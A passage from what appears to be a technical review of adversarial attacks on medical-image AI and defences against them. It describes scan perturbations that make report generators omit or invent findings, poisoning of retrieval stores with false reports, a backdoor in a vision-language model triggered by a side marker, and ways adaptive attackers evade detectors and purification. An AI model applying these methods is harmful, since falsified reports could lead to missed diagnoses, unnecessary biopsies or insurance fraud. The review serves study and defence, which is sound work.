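If the features match closely enough, the decoder will describe x′, and the attacker never needs access to the decoder. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applied this idea to image-captioning models, using a GAN to produce images whose internal features led to a chosen wrong caption. According to *AICAttack* (2024), most other attacks on captioning models assumed full knowledge of the target.

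The features of x′ describe a whole scan, however, so the report may also include unrelated findings from another patient, such as a pacemaker. To change a single finding, the attacker has to separate it from the rest of the features. *SliceWorld* (2026), a CT report generator, offers some evidence that this is possible. In one example, the researchers set the model's internal lesion signal to zero, and the report lost its sentence about an opacity next to the lining of the lung but still described the surrounding anatomy. In another, they inserted a lesion signal from a different patient, and the report gained an adrenal mass. They present these edits as a tool for analysis. The edits changed the model's internal state, not the scan, so an attacker would still have to find a pixel change with the same effect.

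### One wrong word in sixty

In the pneumothorax example, 59 of the 60 words stay the same, so the BLEU-1 score between the true and false reports is 59/60, or about 0.98. BLEU-4 is still about 0.96, because the new word changes only two of the word pairs, three of the triples and four of the four-word sequences. For comparison, R2Gen's ordinary reports score about 0.10 on BLEU-4 when compared with the radiologists' reports.

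Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, warned that changing a single negation can make the diagnosis wrong while BLEU stays high. To test scoring methods, *CT-FineBench* (2026) creates inaccurate reports by instructing a language model to change details such as size, position and severity while keeping the wording as similar as possible. The instructions rule out changing whether a finding is present, so the test covers changing "large" to "small" but not "no" to "small".

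Word scores also react to harmless differences in phrasing, so *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gives more weight to scores based on abnormalities, which would catch the false pneumothorax. But a labeller that only marks pneumothorax as present or absent doesn't distinguish left from right, and a doctor who inserted a chest drain on the wrong side would do serious harm.

### Omitted and invented findings in CT reports

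Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, attacked models built specifically to write chest CT reports. They first defined which changes to a report would be clinically realistic and dangerous, then designed a targeted attack to produce them by altering both the CT volume and the text prompt that tells the model what to write. They tested it on two current generators with a public dataset of chest CT scans. The attack made the generators omit and fabricate high-risk findings such as nodules or lesions, which could lead to missed diagnoses or unnecessary biopsies. As far as they know, nobody had previously shown that current CT report generators can be deceived in this way.

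This is more direct evidence about report generators than attacks on classifiers provide, because the researchers changed findings in the generated text itself. It shows that the attack is possible under their conditions, which include control over the prompt. In a hospital, the software supplier would often write the prompt and prevent users from accessing it. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, make that assumption about the systems they attack and expect tampering with a fixed prompt to be easy to detect. For such a product, the relevant question is how much an attacker can achieve by changing only the scan.

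### An attack confined to the background

MedFocusLeak, the attack in *When Background Matters*, changes only parts of the image that the researchers consider irrelevant to the diagnosis. It needs no access to the target model's weights.

The attacker first uses GPT-4, a language model, to make a few small edits to the findings, such as changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The attacker then turns the false text into a target for the image features. A segmentation model marks the diagnostic region, and PGD changes patches outside it to move the scan's features towards the target. To calculate the gradients, the attacker uses four public versions of CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar features, and hopes that the altered scan will also work against other models.

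An extra loss term tries to move the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, away from the disease:

L_attn = log(attention on the diagnostic region) − log(attention on the background)

If 80% of the attention is on the diagnostic region and 20% on the background, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If the split changes to 40% and 60%, the loss falls to about −0.41. The attack therefore leaves the evidence of disease on the scan and is designed to draw the model's attention away from it.

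The researchers tested MedFocusLeak on 1,000 images and six vision-language models. For each image, the model received the same prompt with the original and the altered version. GPT-4 then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the attack had changed the answer. The table gives the average ratings for chest X-rays and CT scans, with the best result from five older attacks for comparison.

| Model | X-ray, MedFocusLeak | X-ray, best older attack | CT, MedFocusLeak | CT, best older attack |
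|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| InternVL | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

MedFocusLeak had the highest score in every row, though often by a small margin. Scores also varied a lot by image type. On BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model, the score was 0.93 for MRI scans but only 0.29 for mammograms.

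In one of the paper's examples, a model described a possible tumour on a brain MRI scan, but called the scan normal after the attack. In another, the attack changed a model's description from a possible pigmented skin lesion to a suspected melanoma.

The researchers conclude from the low scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 that models designed to reason step by step resist attacks better. But these models differ from the others in many ways, including how closely their image encoders resemble the CLIP models used to build the attack. An attack built on the target model might be much more effective against them. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested PGD on fine-tuned models that answer questions about medical images, and accuracy dropped to roughly 25%.

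To see which parts of MedFocusLeak mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and also tried smaller pixel changes:

| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, ε = 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Image part of the target only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text part of the target only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| No attention loss | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
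| ε = 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| ε = 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The attention loss and the pixel budget both made a large difference on Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini. The attack's reliance on a large budget undermines the claim that its changes are imperceptible. The full attack uses 16 times the budget that Ma and colleagues needed to bring a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to zero. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, gave the altered images an average quality of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still interpretable, and 5 means the image is indistinguishable from the original.

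Parts of a medical scan called "background" may also matter to the full report, even if they look irrelevant to one diagnosis. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray, for example, looks at the bones and soft tissues as well as the lungs.

### A language model as the judge

The scores are averages of GPT-4's ratings, not success rates. GPT-4 was instructed to reserve 0.2 to 0.3 for answers whose medical meaning hasn't changed, so MedVLM-R1's score of 0.25 at the smallest pixel budget is what an attack with no effect should receive.

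If every successful attack scored 0.9 and every failure 0.25, GPT-5's score of 0.46 on chest X-rays would mean that about a third of the attacks worked, and InternVL's 0.73 would mean that about three-quarters did. These conversions are rough, since many answers presumably scored in between.

Answers that name the wrong kind of scan or bring in unrelated medical information score below 0.2. FOA-Attack, an older method, scored 0.08 against GPT-5 on chest X-rays, which is lower than an attack with no effect would score. It may have disrupted GPT-5's answers severely, but in a way that the scoring instructions required GPT-4 to penalise. This scoring makes sense for measuring believable deception, but it is misleading as a measure of how stable the models are. It also favours MedFocusLeak, whose false findings follow nearly the same rules as the scoring instructions.

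GPT-4 also compared each model's answer about the altered image with that model's answer about the clean image, not with the correct diagnosis. If a model missed pneumonia on the clean X-ray and found it on the altered one, the attack could score highly for correcting a mistake. The paper doesn't report a control in which each model was asked about the same clean image twice and GPT-4 rated the difference, so it's unclear how much of the score comes from ordinary variation between answers.

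The interns' ratings give some independent support. They rated the altered text 3.94 out of 5 for its potential to mislead, where 3 meant mildly misleading and 5 meant likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. But they saw the clean and altered answers side by side, so their ratings don't show whether a doctor would notice the error when reading a single report.

The paper's summary scores also contain mistakes. The paper describes MedFocusLeak's combined score of 0.408 on GPT-5 as nearly double the best older attack's 0.225, but its table lists an older attack at 0.330. The combined score is supposed to be the geometric mean of GPT-4's rating and the similarity of the two images, but the main tables give their product. For GPT-5 on chest X-rays, the product is 0.39 and the geometric mean would be 0.63. The separate ratings are easier to interpret than either version of the combined score.

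None of the six models is a dedicated report generator such as R2Gen. General vision-language models can write radiology findings when asked, so the results are relevant. However, a small decoder trained only on radiology reports might respond quite differently to the same image changes.

### Changing which reports a generator looks up

A generator that looks up past cases turns the new scan into a list of features, compares it with the features of every stored entry and passes the closest matches to the language model. A small shift in the scan's features can therefore change which reference text the language model receives. Suppose the best genuine match has a similarity of 0.61 and a report on a different disease has 0.58. If the generator passes on only the closest match, an attack that raises the second figure by 0.04 causes the language model to receive the report on the different disease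 instead.

Medusa, an attack by Shang and colleagues, alters the scan's pixels. Its loss function favours changes that move the scan's features towards texts about a false diagnosis and away from the correct reports. The attacker can't see the target system's weights, so they build the attack on several other image-text models. Shang and colleagues suggest that someone might use it to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis and claim money from a hospital or insurer.

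The attack was tested on two tasks, writing reports about pneumonia and diagnosing oedema (fluid build-up), with three retrieval models and two language models, LLaVA and LLaVA-Med. The average success rate was over 90% "under appropriate parameter configuration", but a real attacker may not know which settings will suit an unseen system. Both language models are small, with about seven billion parameters each, and it's unclear whether a stronger model would be misled as easily by the wrong reports or would detect that they don't match the scan.

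### False reports in the store

If attackers can add entries to the store, one false entry can affect many patients. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this with an attack called M³Att.

The attacker doesn't know which scans doctors will submit. But chest X-rays closely resemble one another, so the researchers sorted a sample of images into 40 groups and planted one false case for each. These false cases made up less than 1% of the store. The researchers changed each planted image slightly to bring its features closer to the centre of its group, which makes the system more likely to retrieve it. In one example, a planted image's chance of appearing among the top five matches rose from 0.01% to 5%.

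GPT-5 rewrote the accompanying reports. The researchers relied on points where doctors could reasonably disagree, because a language model with medical knowledge may ignore or correct blatant errors. A "massive" finding might become "moderate", viral pneumonia might become fluid in the lungs, or a recommendation for an immediate CT scan might become a follow-up in six months.

The researchers then asked five models to write reports on chest X-rays and used language models to score the reports. The table shows factual consistency on MIMIC-CXR. The figures for the clean and poisoned stores are averages over retrieval models.

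| Model | No retrieval | Clean store | Poisoned store | Only cases that retrieved a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.3% | 45.2% | 37.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17.2% | 39.6% | 35.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | 12.2% | 27.9% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA-Med | 7.2% | 16.2% | 12.8% | 9.5% |

The poisoned store lowered factual consistency by about 5 percentage points on average, which is modest for a planned attack but large given that fewer than 1% of the entries were poisoned. The last column shows the effect when the system retrieved a false report. In those cases, GPT-5 and Claude did worse than they had without retrieval. The other three models did about as well or better, so for them the false reports mostly cancelled the benefit of retrieval. These comparisons are approximate because the last column covers only some of the cases.

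M³Att's advantage over an older attack that alters only the text was also small, at about 2.4 points on this measure. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 8.78%, covers question answering and the classification of tissue samples as well as report writing.

An overall consistency score may understate the danger. A report that describes every finding correctly but recommends a scan in six months instead of immediately could score well and still delay treatment for cancer. The score could also overstate the danger if a report loses points for several minor errors that no doctor would act on.

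Retrieved reports can mislead a generator even when no one is attacking it. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes how systems retrieve reports for similar-looking images that don't match the patient's condition. It presents a generator that weighs retrieved evidence more carefully. In a test on 22 outside examinations, doctors still found unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in nine cases, compared with 20 for the baseline model.

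Attackers can also plant false text during training. *BadToken* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a vision-language model add harmful text to its description of an X-ray whenever a certain mark appears. The researchers used a mark like the "L" that radiographers use to label the left side, and trained the model on 2,000 chest X-rays with diagnoses written by GPT-4. The backdoor worked on 98% of 50 test images, though one clean image also triggered it. With only 50 images, the true success rate could be below 90%. An ordinary-looking mark makes the trigger hard to notice, but genuine marks are then more likely to set off the backdoor and reveal it.

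### Reports that barely depend on the image

Researchers who test a report generator's robustness first need to check that its reports depend on the scan. If a model wrote the same normal report for every patient, its gradient with respect to the image would be zero, and no attack on the pixels could change its report.

In 2021, Babar and colleagues showed that report generators of that time could score worse than a single fixed report. They selected one report from the training data and gave it to every patient in the test set. On a public chest X-ray dataset from Indiana University, the fixed report had a diagnostic accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.877 for Show, Attend and Tell, a widely used captioning method that they had trained on the same data. The fixed report also scored higher on BLEU-4.

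The fixed report scored well partly because most patients don't have most diseases. If the accuracy covers 14 labels, 0.91 means about 1.3 wrong labels per patient, and a report that mentions no disease could easily achieve that.

The result of their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They shuffled the reports that Show, Attend and Tell had generated, so that each patient received a report on somebody else's X-ray. Accuracy fell only from 0.877 to 0.862, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If an attack on this model left its reports unchanged, the most likely explanation would be that the X-ray had little influence on them.

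More recent generators can have a similar problem. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four published CT report generators with their own system, CLarGen. They measured how often each one found rare and common diseases, and how varied its language was. They measured variety as the number of equally common word pairs that would have the same entropy as the word pairs in the model's reports, so a model that repeats a few stock sentences gets a low number.

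| Source of reports | BLEU | Clinical F1 | Rare findings reported | Common findings reported | Effective number of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMF | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0% | 18.7% | 271 |
| CT-CHAT | 0.277 | 0.189 | 3.5% | 20.7% | 392 |
| Reg2RG | 0.275 | 0.185 | 8.8% | 19.5% | 528 |
| HULU-Med | 0.239 | 0.194 | 5.8% | 30.0% | 1,393 |
| CLarGen | 0.208 | 0.486 | 62.8% | 62.2% | 1,826 |
| Radiologists | – | – | 100% | 99.9% | 2,402 |

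The four older systems have higher BLEU scores than CLarGen but miss most of the disease. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues call this failure template collapse. They blame small datasets, in which most findings are absent from most scans, and a training loss that rewards common phrases. HULU-Med's language is fairly varied but its clinical score is no better, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

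These figures limit what an omission attack can show. CT-CHAT would mention a rare finding in about 35 of 1,000 scans that contain it, and an attacker could remove it only from those reports. SAMF mentioned none of the rare findings, so an attacker would have nothing to remove. An attack would appear almost perfect on both models if a study counted every missing finding as a success, but the models might appear robust if it counted only changed reports.

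Shuffling the scans between patients first would avoid both mistakes. The researcher would then attack only the findings that the generator reports from the right patient's scan and drops when given another patient's scan.

By this test, a more accurate generator may look more vulnerable. CLarGen predicts 18 findings from the scan, uses them to look up similar reports, and then has a language model write the text. Because its reports depend much more on the scan, an attacker has more correct findings to remove. Its separate prediction step also resembles the classifiers that researchers have attacked many times, and its search for similar reports is another possible target.

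## Defences tested on medical image classifiers

A report generator such as CLarGen, which predicts findings before it writes, contains something close to an ordinary classifier. Researchers have tested most defences for medical images on classifiers. Many change the network's training, while others leave the network alone and try to detect altered scans or clean them before classification.

### Training on the worst case

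Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the allowed change δ that does the most damage to the current network. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the developer does the following:

1. Take a batch of scans with their correct labels.
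2. Run PGD on each scan against the network's current weights.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered scans, still with the correct labels, and update the weights.
4. Move on to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the update has changed the network.

An ordinary training update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD with K steps adds about K more of each, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as long.

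Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Suppose a faint shadow makes a patch of lung six grey levels brighter than healthy tissue. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to three grey levels can darken the patch in the sick patient and brighten it in the healthy one until the two look the same. A network trained against that attacker learns to ignore the shadow, even when nobody is attacking. With ε at 8/255, a common choice for photographs, the attacker can hide brightness differences of up to 16 grey levels, which is a lot to lose in radiology, where the finding may be a faint shadow.

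### A benchmark on retinas, skin and chest X-rays

For their survey, Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with five kinds of adversarial training and attacked each version. PGD-AT is the basic method described above. TRADES also penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered image, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network gets wrong. HAT adds helper images to recover accuracy on clean images. MPAdvT, designed for medical models, varies the attack's strength and number of steps.

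All five used ε = 8/255 in training. The table gives accuracy on two-class tasks, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four strong attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

| Training | Retina, clean | Retina, ε = 1/255 | Retina, ε = 8/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, ε = 1/255 | Skin, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 64.9% | 36.9% | 1.6% |
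| PGD-AT | 58.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 25.4% | 62.3% | 58.0% | 18.9% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 49.2% | 61.1% | 58.9% | 32.3% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% | 35.7% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 68.6% | 63.2% | 22.3% |

Changes of one grey level barely reduced the defended networks' performance, though they ruined the ordinary network's performance on retinal images. On clean retinal images, the defended networks lost 9 to 16 percentage points, although the survey calls the loss on clean images slight.

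At 8/255, every defended network in the table did worse than a program that gives every patient the more common label. In a two-class test, such a program is right at least half the time, and no attack can change its answer. MART lost the least accuracy under attack on retinal images, but it started at only 55% on clean images.

Adversarial training worked better against attackers who did not have the model's weights. Dong and colleagues used PGD to generate adversarial images on a different network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and then tested the target models on them. Accuracy on retinal images was 55.8% with PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) and 10.4% without it.

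On chest X-rays, they trained on 8,000 images with 14 possible diseases and measured AUC under PGD:

| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| PGD-AT at 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.626 | 0.531 | 0.355 |
| PGD-AT at 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.304 |

Here the defence did not reduce performance on clean images, and training with the smaller perturbation budget improved it. Dong and colleagues suggest that small perturbations work like extra training data because chest X-rays all show much the same anatomy. That may be true for a training set of 8,000, but the benefit could well disappear with more data. When attacks reached a strength of 4/255, the defended networks performed close to chance.

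Segmentation models withstood attacks best. Adversarial training lowered a lung-segmentation model's IoU on clean X-rays only slightly, from 0.977 to 0.964. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the model scored 0.753 with adversarial training and 0.136 without it. Lungs are large, however, so this result doesn't show that the defence would preserve the outline of a small tumour.

Larger networks also gained more from the defence. With PGD-AT on four grades of retinal disease, a large Wide-ResNet kept 41.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 24.2% for the much smaller MobileNetV2. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* also found MobileNetV2 exceptionally hard to defend on skin images. The ranking of the training methods was much less stable. HAT was the worst of the five on ResNet-18, with 1.7% accuracy on the same retinal task, but the best on the other two networks.

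In another of the survey's experiments, one closer to report generation, Dong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a medical CLIP model on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on three other chest X-ray collections without further training. Under PGD, the best method's AUC fell from 0.866 to 0.694 on CheXpert and from 0.627 to 0.505 on PadChest, which covers 192 diseases. They conclude that the robustness carries over well to new datasets, but the PadChest result under attack is close to chance, and their table doesn't include an undefended CLIP model for comparison.

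### How a weak test flatters a defence

When Dong and colleagues ran FGSM on the undefended network with four retinal grades, its accuracy rose from 9.2% at a budget of 4/255 to 20.4% at 8/255. This happened because FGSM's single step overshot, not because the network had become more robust. A perfect attacker would do at least as well with the larger budget, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

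The same thing can make a defence look good. This is how the HAT network did on the four retinal grades at 8/255, depending on who attacked it:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.3% |
| PGD | 11.3% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 6.3% |
| AutoAttack | 1.7% |

The network classified 32 of the 240 test images correctly under FGSM and four under AutoAttack. Square Attack's result is a warning sign. It uses only the network's outputs, so if it beats PGD, which uses the gradients, PGD has not worked properly.

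Strong attacks take time, which is probably one reason people skip them. AutoAttack took 739 seconds on the retinal images, while PGD took 23 and FGSM took less than one. Of the roughly 70 medical defence studies in the survey's table, about five list AutoAttack among their tests, and seven list only FGSM.

A defence can also stop PGD by breaking the gradient, without making the network's answers any more stable. In the simplest case, software rounds each pixel to the nearest ten grey levels. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image. A slightly larger change still moves pixels from one rounded level to the next. An attacker can get past this defence by keeping the rounding when running the network forward and ignoring it when calculating the gradient.

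*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) describes a defence for COVID-19 scans that replaces pixel values with intervals in a similar way. It did well against six attacks, but all six rely on gradients, so the result doesn't show whether the defence is robust or just hard to differentiate. The same doubt applies to *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN Based Medical Diagnostics*, which combines an X-ray network with a random forest and tests the pair with PGD. A random forest has no useful gradient because it decides by yes-or-no thresholds, so PGD can directly attack only the network. Square Attack would be a better test because it doesn't use gradients.

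The last problem is testing a defence with an attack that ignores part of it. If a hospital adds a detector or a step that cleans the image, the attack has to take it into account, and a standard attack package won't do that automatically. This is less of a problem for adversarial training, which adds nothing when the network is in use. The trained network also normally has usable gradients, so AutoAttack is already close to an adaptive attack on it.

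### Separate normalisation for clean and altered scans

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to get robustness without losing clean accuracy. They blamed the loss on over-smoothing. To a first approximation, the worst change within a budget ε raises the loss by

ε · ‖∇ₓ L‖₁

which is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all the pixels. Adversarial training pushes this sum down, and in doing so makes the network less sensitive to everything, including useful detail.

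As a remedy, Han and colleagues gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean scans and one for altered scans, and shared all the other weights. Batch normalisation rescales each internal feature using its average and spread from training. Altered scans have different averages from clean ones, so a shared layer would have to use values between the two. Each update lowered the sum of the losses on clean and altered scans. They used ten PGD steps with ε at 0.005, a little over one grey level.

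An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with two sets of layers, trained on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, showed no significant difference in AUC from an ordinary network. On two smaller datasets, of knee MRI and lung CT, adversarial training with a single set of layers clearly reduced the AUC. Adding the second set reversed most of that reduction.

The comparison that found no significant difference could easily have missed a moderate loss in performance, because the CheXpert test set had only 202 X-rays and the team counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the defended network did slightly worse than the ordinary one on enlarged heart, oedema and atelectasis.

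The bigger difficulty is choosing a set of layers when a scan arrives. Han and colleagues report that the loss changes shape dramatically when they switch sets. The clean set keeps its accuracy because adversarial training hasn't smoothed its loss, but that smoothing protects the other set. A hospital that always used the clean layers would get the good AUC but perhaps little protection. An attacker who knew this would attack the network while it was using its clean layers. To show both accuracy and protection, a study would have to report clean and attacked scores for the same layers.

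Hao, Arefan and colleagues raise the same objection in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2024). When they tried separate layers on two sets of mammograms, the AUC was about 0.55 on both clean and attacked images. They were promoting a rival method and had far fewer images, so their test is not a fair replication.

Han and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training makes a network easier to interpret. For 100 images from each dataset, they made saliency maps, which show the pixels where a small change would most affect the loss. Six radiologists rated how well each map pointed to the disease, from 0 (no connection) to 5 (clear and unambiguous).

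| Scans | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of layers | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The ordinary maps were nearly useless. The best maps scored much higher but still averaged below 3, the score for a definite partial match. Random noise in training didn't explain the improvement. In a separate check, one radiologist scored maps from noise-trained networks 1.14 and 1.35, and maps from an adversarially trained network 2.14. Nobody tested whether the maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

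More recent work on retinal images uses the same property. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* guides a diffusion model with an adversarially trained classifier, because following an ordinary classifier's gradients can leave the image looking much the same. The method shows what an eye would look like with a different diagnosis, and a forger might want to produce such images too.

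### Two defences for mammograms

Hao and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, call their method adversarially robust feature learning (ARFL). It trains on clean and altered mammograms in equal numbers and adds a loss term:

L_robust = − average of σ(|f · y|)

f is the value of a feature at one position in the network's last convolutional layer, y is +1 or −1 for the two diagnoses, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Hao and colleagues say that this rewards features that correlate with the correct diagnosis. But because y is +1 or −1, |f · y| equals |f|. As printed, the term rewards large features whatever the diagnosis, so if ARFL works, it's probably for a different reason.

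They tested it on 4,346 mammograms from their own institution and 5,202 from a public Chinese collection, with a VGG16 network. These are the AUCs:

| Training | Pittsburgh, clean | Pittsburgh, attacked | Chinese, clean | Chinese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Altered images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Half clean, half altered | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
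| Half and half, with ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.619 |

On the Chinese images, training on a mix of clean and altered scans produced nearly all of the improvement in AUC under attack, and ARFL added only 0.01. ARFL seems to have helped more on the Pittsburgh images, although the AUC under attack for the network trained on half clean and half altered scans varied a lot between the five test splits, with a standard deviation of 0.094.

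The attack, however, was very weak. The team trained with ε at 0.01 but tested with ε at 0.0001, about a fortieth of one grey level. Saving the attacked image, even as a 12-bit file with 4,096 levels, would round every pixel back to its original value. The team chose the small budget to make the attack invisible, but Finlayson and colleagues judged changes 200 times larger to be invisible. ARFL may well resist a stronger attack, since the training used one, but these results don't show whether it does.

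The group's second defence, label independent data augmentation (LIDA), deals with forgeries made by GANs. Carey, in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, reports the figures from a conference talk in 2023:

| Training | AUC, clean | AUC, forged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.461 |
| Adversarial, with GAN images | 0.412 | 0.999 |
| LIDA | 0.630 | 0.637 |

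The AUC of 0.999 is suspiciously high, and the researchers attribute it to label leakage. Most likely, one GAN adds cancers to healthy images and another removes them from cancerous ones, so the traces each GAN leaves reveal an image's original label. A network that learns to tell the two GANs apart will then score almost perfectly on forgeries without learning anything about cancer. This network did worse than guessing on clean mammograms.

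LIDA lowered the score on forgeries to a believable level, but a new generator would leave different traces, and the reported figures don't separate old generators from new ones. It's also unclear what the network is detecting. If a forgery has really removed a cancer, a classifier that still labels the image as cancer must be using traces the forger left, and a better forger would leave fewer of them.

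ARFL's AUC under attack on the Pittsburgh images is 0.637 in Carey's article and 0.678 in the later preprint. The figures for the ordinary network and the rival methods are the same in both, so the team may have improved ARFL in between.

### Adding generated images to the training data

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and diffusion models can supply it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) added up to 50 million generated images to the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday photographs. It also used the diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal, and found that this raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

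The test is a good one, but the gain may not carry over to scans. A generated picture of a frog nearly always matches its label, but a generated X-ray may not show the disease it is labelled with, and a network trained on it would learn the error. The same risk applies to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, which retrained a classifier on its attack images with the original labels.

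Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating a scan or changing its contrast, carries less of this risk. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined augmentation with adversarial training and compared the combination with six other training methods on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. They report that the combination was the most robust to attack on all three image types, performed better on images unlike those in the training set, and kept accuracy high on images that had not been attacked.

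### Detecting altered scans

A detector only has to flag an adversarial scan, not diagnose it correctly. The hospital can then ask a radiologist to read the scan without the software. For a report generator, this fallback would be simple because the radiologist would write the report as usual.

Ma and colleagues found medical attacks easy to detect. They tried four detectors, all of which use the classifier's internal features rather than the image's pixels. For example, one measures how close an image's features are to those of known images, and another is a small classifier trained directly on the features. Detectors of the second kind reached an AUC above 0.98 against every attack on retinal, chest X-ray and skin images, and a detector trained on one attack also worked on others. Ma and colleagues think the attacks are easy to detect because they change large areas outside the diseased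 region, which gives the altered image very unusual features.

A detector with an AUC of 0.98 might catch 90% of altered scans while flagging 5% of clean ones. If very few scans are altered, nearly all of its alarms would be false, as would those raised by radiologists looking for forgeries.

More importantly, the attackers in that experiment were trying only to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker would raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score at the same time. Researchers have since built such an attack, the hierarchical feature constraint, which changes the diagnosis and hides the unusual features. According to Ashraf and colleagues, it evaded detection on X-rays and retinal photographs with two standard networks. So the 2019 result holds for attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Newer attacks might also evade a detector without being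 designed to. LatAtk, from Li and colleagues, changes only the lesion, which would remove the clue if Ma and colleagues' explanation is right.

Some later detectors don't need examples of attacks. One that Dong and colleagues describe learns the normal range of features from clean scans and rejects any scan whose features fall outside it. This should help with unfamiliar attacks, but the hierarchical feature constraint is designed to keep the features of altered scans within that range.

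### Cleaning the scan first

Cleaning images appeals to hospitals because they can put it in front of an existing product without retraining anything. Ashraf and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to turn attacked chest X-rays of children back into clean ones. They then passed the results to pneumonia classifiers.

PGD lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it by up to 16%. Even if both figures came from the same setting, the autoencoder would have recovered only about a quarter of the loss. That is a poor result against standard attacks for a defence that the paper says outperforms the state of the art.

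If ψ is the cleaning step, the adaptive attacker solves

maximise L(θ, ψ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An autoencoder is a neural network, so an attacker can compute the gradient through it back to the pixels. Some defences that clean the image use randomness, which makes this harder. MedRDF, for instance, makes several noisy copies of a scan, denoises each one and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. An attacker can still average the gradient over many such runs.

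Dong and colleagues warn that cleaning a medical image may remove the informative part along with the attack, because that part is often only a few pixels. A network trained mostly on healthy lungs has difficulty distinguishing a small nodule from noise.

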